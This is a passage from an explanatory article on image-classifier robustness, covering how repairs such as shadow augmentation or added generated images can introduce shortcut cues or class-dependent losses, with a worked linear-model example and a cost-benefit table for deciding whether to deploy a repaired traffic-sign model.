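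Alavi then reproduced the effect with photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, some with a watermark. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images, and the watermark in 90%. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on images with swapped backgrounds lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading. Fine-tuning it instead on images with the watermark added or removed at random lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with swapped backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and 98.2% when the training images varied both cues. A CLIP vision transformer showed changes in the same directions.

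The ResNet-50 results are averages over five training runs. But the work is a single-author preprint, and the author used AI assistants to draft the proofs and implement the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

A tester can find out which explanation applies by changing only the watermark and measuring how far the model's score moves. If the score moves further after the repair than before, the model relies on the watermark more. If it moves equally far but errors increase, the model has lost another cue that had helped it classify images correctly. Repairing a weakness to shadows could have the same side effect. If the model learns to depend less on color because shadows alter it, it could misclassify signs with a dirty or damaged symbol that it used to recognize by color.

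The evidence for such trade-offs on natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures repainted in different textures. They report that this made the classifier rely more on watermarks when identifying cartons, by 6 points on one measure. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so 6 points is three photographs. Across all categories, adding a watermark lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy by 25.9 points, compared with 25.4 points before retraining.

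### When the editing program leaves a cue

A model can learn any visible cue that goes with a label, even one that people would ignore. Yin and colleagues recall an experiment with images of handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel encoded the right answer. Networks trained on these images performed poorly once the pixel was removed.

Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a faint watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. When Li and colleagues overlaid similar text on all the validation photographs, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Their text had different wording, so the classifier was responding to the presence of a watermark, not its wording. The original validation photographs of cartons have no watermark, so the standard test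 had not revealed the problem.

Generated images can introduce a misleading cue if they differ from photographs in texture, sharpness or compression. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 generated images, and 900 of them show stop signs. The generator's texture then predicts "stop sign" in the training data. A model that learns this cue could score higher on held-out generated images without getting better at recognizing stop signs. It could also start mistaking real photographs with a similar texture, perhaps from heavy compression, for stop signs.

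The developer can prevent this by making the trace uninformative. The same program should process a similar proportion of images from every category, including some well-lit images to which it adds no shadow. The trace then appears with all labels, both with and without shadows, so using it doesn't help the model. Neither the digit experiment nor the carton experiment used generated images, so it is unknown how often repairs cause this problem.

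### When an edit blurs the line between categories

Augmentation relies on the altered image still matching its label. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, showed that this can hold for some categories and fail for others. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with random crops and varied how small the crops could be. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. Each figure is an average over 20 networks.

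The damage also carried over to another task. The researchers froze the trained layers and fitted a new last layer to photographs of plants and animals. Cropping images during the original training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. A developer who fine-tunes an existing network may therefore inherit weaknesses from an augmentation that somebody else chose.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that such figures overstate the harm. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one category, but the original labels allow only one answer. With newer labels that accept every plausible answer, the number of categories that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. The model recognized barn spiders best with the strongest cropping. The remaining losses are uncertain because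 each category has only 50 test photographs and the researchers compared the strongest cropping with the best of several settings, which makes finding a loss more likely.

Some of the harm was real, and Kirichenko and colleagues explain it with an example. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". A network trained on such crops learns to answer "car" and then misclassifies photographs of wheels. The errors appear in the "wheel" category, although the faulty training images came from "car".

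This explains why it didn't help when Balestriero and colleagues stopped augmenting the categories that lost accuracy. Those categories kept getting worse as the researchers cropped images from the other categories more heavily. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the augmentation for the categories that the network now chose too often, which improved accuracy on the affected group by 2.5%.

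A shadow can make categories hard to tell apart in the same way. If a dark shadow covers the number on a 30 sign, the picture looks like any shadowed speed-limit sign, but training on it still teaches the model to answer "30". The model will then make new errors on shadowed 80 signs. To find the cause, a developer should identify which answer the model gives too often and check the training images with that label.

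Ambiguous images can't explain every loss in a single category, because Balestriero and colleagues found similar effects from weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that doesn't alter the images. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the same question for methods that combine two training images into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that reduced the differences between categories on five collections.

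Wrong labels can do more damage than ambiguous ones when the training images still contain a misleading cue. In one of Alavi's experiments with swapped backgrounds, 5% of the training images showed the wrong type of bird but kept the old label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the 66.5% of ordinary training. In those images the watermark still usually matched the label but the bird did not, so relying on the watermark helped the network fit the labels. Accuracy held up under more wrong labels when the training images varied both the background and the watermark. Alavi edited every training image, so a repair that adds only a few generated images to a large collection would carry less of this risk.

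### A correct example that makes a model worse

Repairing one weakness can worsen others even when every new image is correctly labelled and has no traces of the software that made it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analyses this effect mathematically for linear models, and two features are enough to show it.

The model multiplies two features by two weights and adds the results. The true weights are (1, 0), so the right answer always equals the first feature, and the second is irrelevant. Across all images the features are uncorrelated, and their squares average 1 and 4. For weights θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, the mean squared error is

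error = 1 × (θ<sub>1</sub> − 1)² + 4 × θ<sub>2</sub>²

Suppose that both features are 0 in all the old training images, so any weights fit these images. Many training methods favor small weights, so assume that training chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit. The original model then has weights (0, 0) and an error of 1.

The developer now adds one image with features (1, 1) and the correct answer, 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this image. The true weights (1, 0) do, but the sum of their squares is 1, while for (0.5, 0.5) it is only 0.5. Training therefore chooses (0.5, 0.5), and the error becomes

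1 × (0.5 − 1)² + 4 × 0.5² = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

The model now gets the new image exactly right, but its average error has risen by a quarter. The old images are still in the training set, but they don't help because the wrong weights fit them as well as the right ones do.

The new image doesn't show which of the two features determines the answer, so training attributes half of the answer to each. This makes the first weight more accurate and the second less accurate, and the second affects the error more because its feature takes larger values. If the square of each feature averaged 1, the new image would reduce the error from 1 to 0.5.

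A second image with features (1, −1) and correct answer 1 solves the problem, because the weights must then also satisfy θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub> = 1. Only (1, 0) fits both images, and the error drops to 0. This example meets a general condition in the 2020 paper, that the error doesn't increase if the old and new examples together vary in every direction the features can take.

For a shadow repair, the first feature could be the symbol on a sign and the second a dark patch beside it. If every generated image of a stop sign has the same dark patch, training can't separate the two. Other images should show only the symbol or only the patch. Deep networks aren't linear models, and their training doesn't choose exactly the smallest weights, so the example proves only that a repair can do harm even when the labels are correct and the old data is complete.

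### Ways to avoid the trade-off

Varied augmentation is the best-supported remedy. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, AutoAugment raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 distortions, including fog and low contrast, and lowered it only on pixelation. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on 11 of 12 distortions. The researchers caution that it also made the network more sensitive to some frequencies.

Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the distortions except one and tested them on the one they had left out. Accuracy at low contrast was 90.2%, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training, and accuracy in fog barely changed. Geirhos and colleagues tried the same approach with eight distortions and had much less success. Accuracy on the kind of noise they left out was between 11% and 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Based on Mintun's work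 on similarity, one possible reason is that Yin and colleagues' collection included several closely related kinds of noise and blur, so most distortions they left out were still similar to one used in training. For a shadow repair, this is a reason to vary the shape, softness, darkness and tint of the shadows, and to include other changes in lighting.

Another remedy is to repair several weaknesses together. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble, the best method in the UrbanCars table, trains a separate last layer for each type of augmentation. An additional layer estimates which type of change an image shows and weights their answers accordingly. On ImageNet, the method reduced the classifier's reliance on watermarks, texture and background at once, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.14 points.

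A simpler version did nearly as well on some measures. Training one ordinary last layer on all three augmentations cut the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 to 6.7 points and also improved the classifier on texture and background, so combining the repairs avoided the trade-off here. Separate layers mainly brought larger gains on texture and background.

Repairing several weaknesses together protects only against those weaknesses. Alavi trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, such as a color tint and a border, and varied four of them. When only the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by 42 points. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, similarly points out that researchers usually test whether a model avoids known shortcuts, which doesn't show that it has learned the right features.

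The edits also have to change what they are meant to change. On UrbanCars, Alavi's model was 20.0% accurate on the worst group after ordinary training. Exact edits of both cues raised this to 94.1%, but edits by an image generator raised it only to 72.0%. The generator rarely damaged the object but often left the background unchanged. In Alavi's tests, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the filter changed the background.

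Starting from a model trained on far more data doesn't remove the problem either. Li and colleagues compared a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with one pretrained on 3.6 billion images. The pretrained model lost less accuracy on paintings and other renditions (20 points instead of 50) but more when the background changed (10.4 points instead of 5.4).

Many repairs show no clear trade-off. ShadowCast raised scores more outside real shadows than inside them, and the traffic-sign classifiers lost less than 0.1 points on signs without added shadows. The clearest loss among the shadow repairs is the drop in precision in the change-detection experiment, while the drop on SafeFix's undiagnosed slice is too small to distinguish from chance. But most of these experiments measured only one or two other conditions. Testing the noise-trained network only on unaltered photographs would have shown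 a 2.6-point loss and missed the 25-point loss at low contrast.

### Deciding whether to use the repaired model

If a trade-off remains, the developer has to weigh the errors the repair prevents against those it causes. Suppose 5% of the images the model receives show shadowed signs. The repair lowers the error rate on these images from 20% to 12% but raises it on all others from 4% to 4.5%. The table gives the number of errors in 100,000 images.

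| Images | Errors, original model | Errors, repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 in shadow | 1,000 | 600 |
| 95,000 others | 3,800 | 4,275 |
| Total | 4,800 | 4,875 |

The overall error rate rises from 4.8% to 4.875%, or by 0.075 points. By this measure, the developer should keep the original model.

The repair removes 400 errors in shadow and adds 475 elsewhere, so it reduces total harm only if an error in shadow is more than 475/400, or about 1.19, times as harmful as an error elsewhere. This could be true if the shadowed signs are mostly stop signs at tree-lined junctions and the other errors mostly involve parking signs. The developer should estimate the relative harm before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a ratio afterwards that justifies the repair.

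The repair lowers the overall error rate only when more than about 5.9% of the images are shadowed. It could therefore help in a sunny city but not in a cloudy one, or in summer but not in winter.

Both calculations treat the other images as one group, which can hide a serious new weakness. If 2,000 of the 95,000 images show fog and all 475 additional errors are on those images, the error rate in fog rises by almost 24 percentage points. The developer might then reject the repair even if errors in shadow are harmful.

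It may also be possible to keep both models and use the repaired one only for shadowed images. With a perfect shadow detector, this would leave 600 + 3,800 = 4,400 errors. A realistic detector might miss 20% of the shadowed images and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the two models, the total is about 4,500 errors, which is fewer than either model makes alone. This approach requires storing and maintaining a second model and testing the detector separately.
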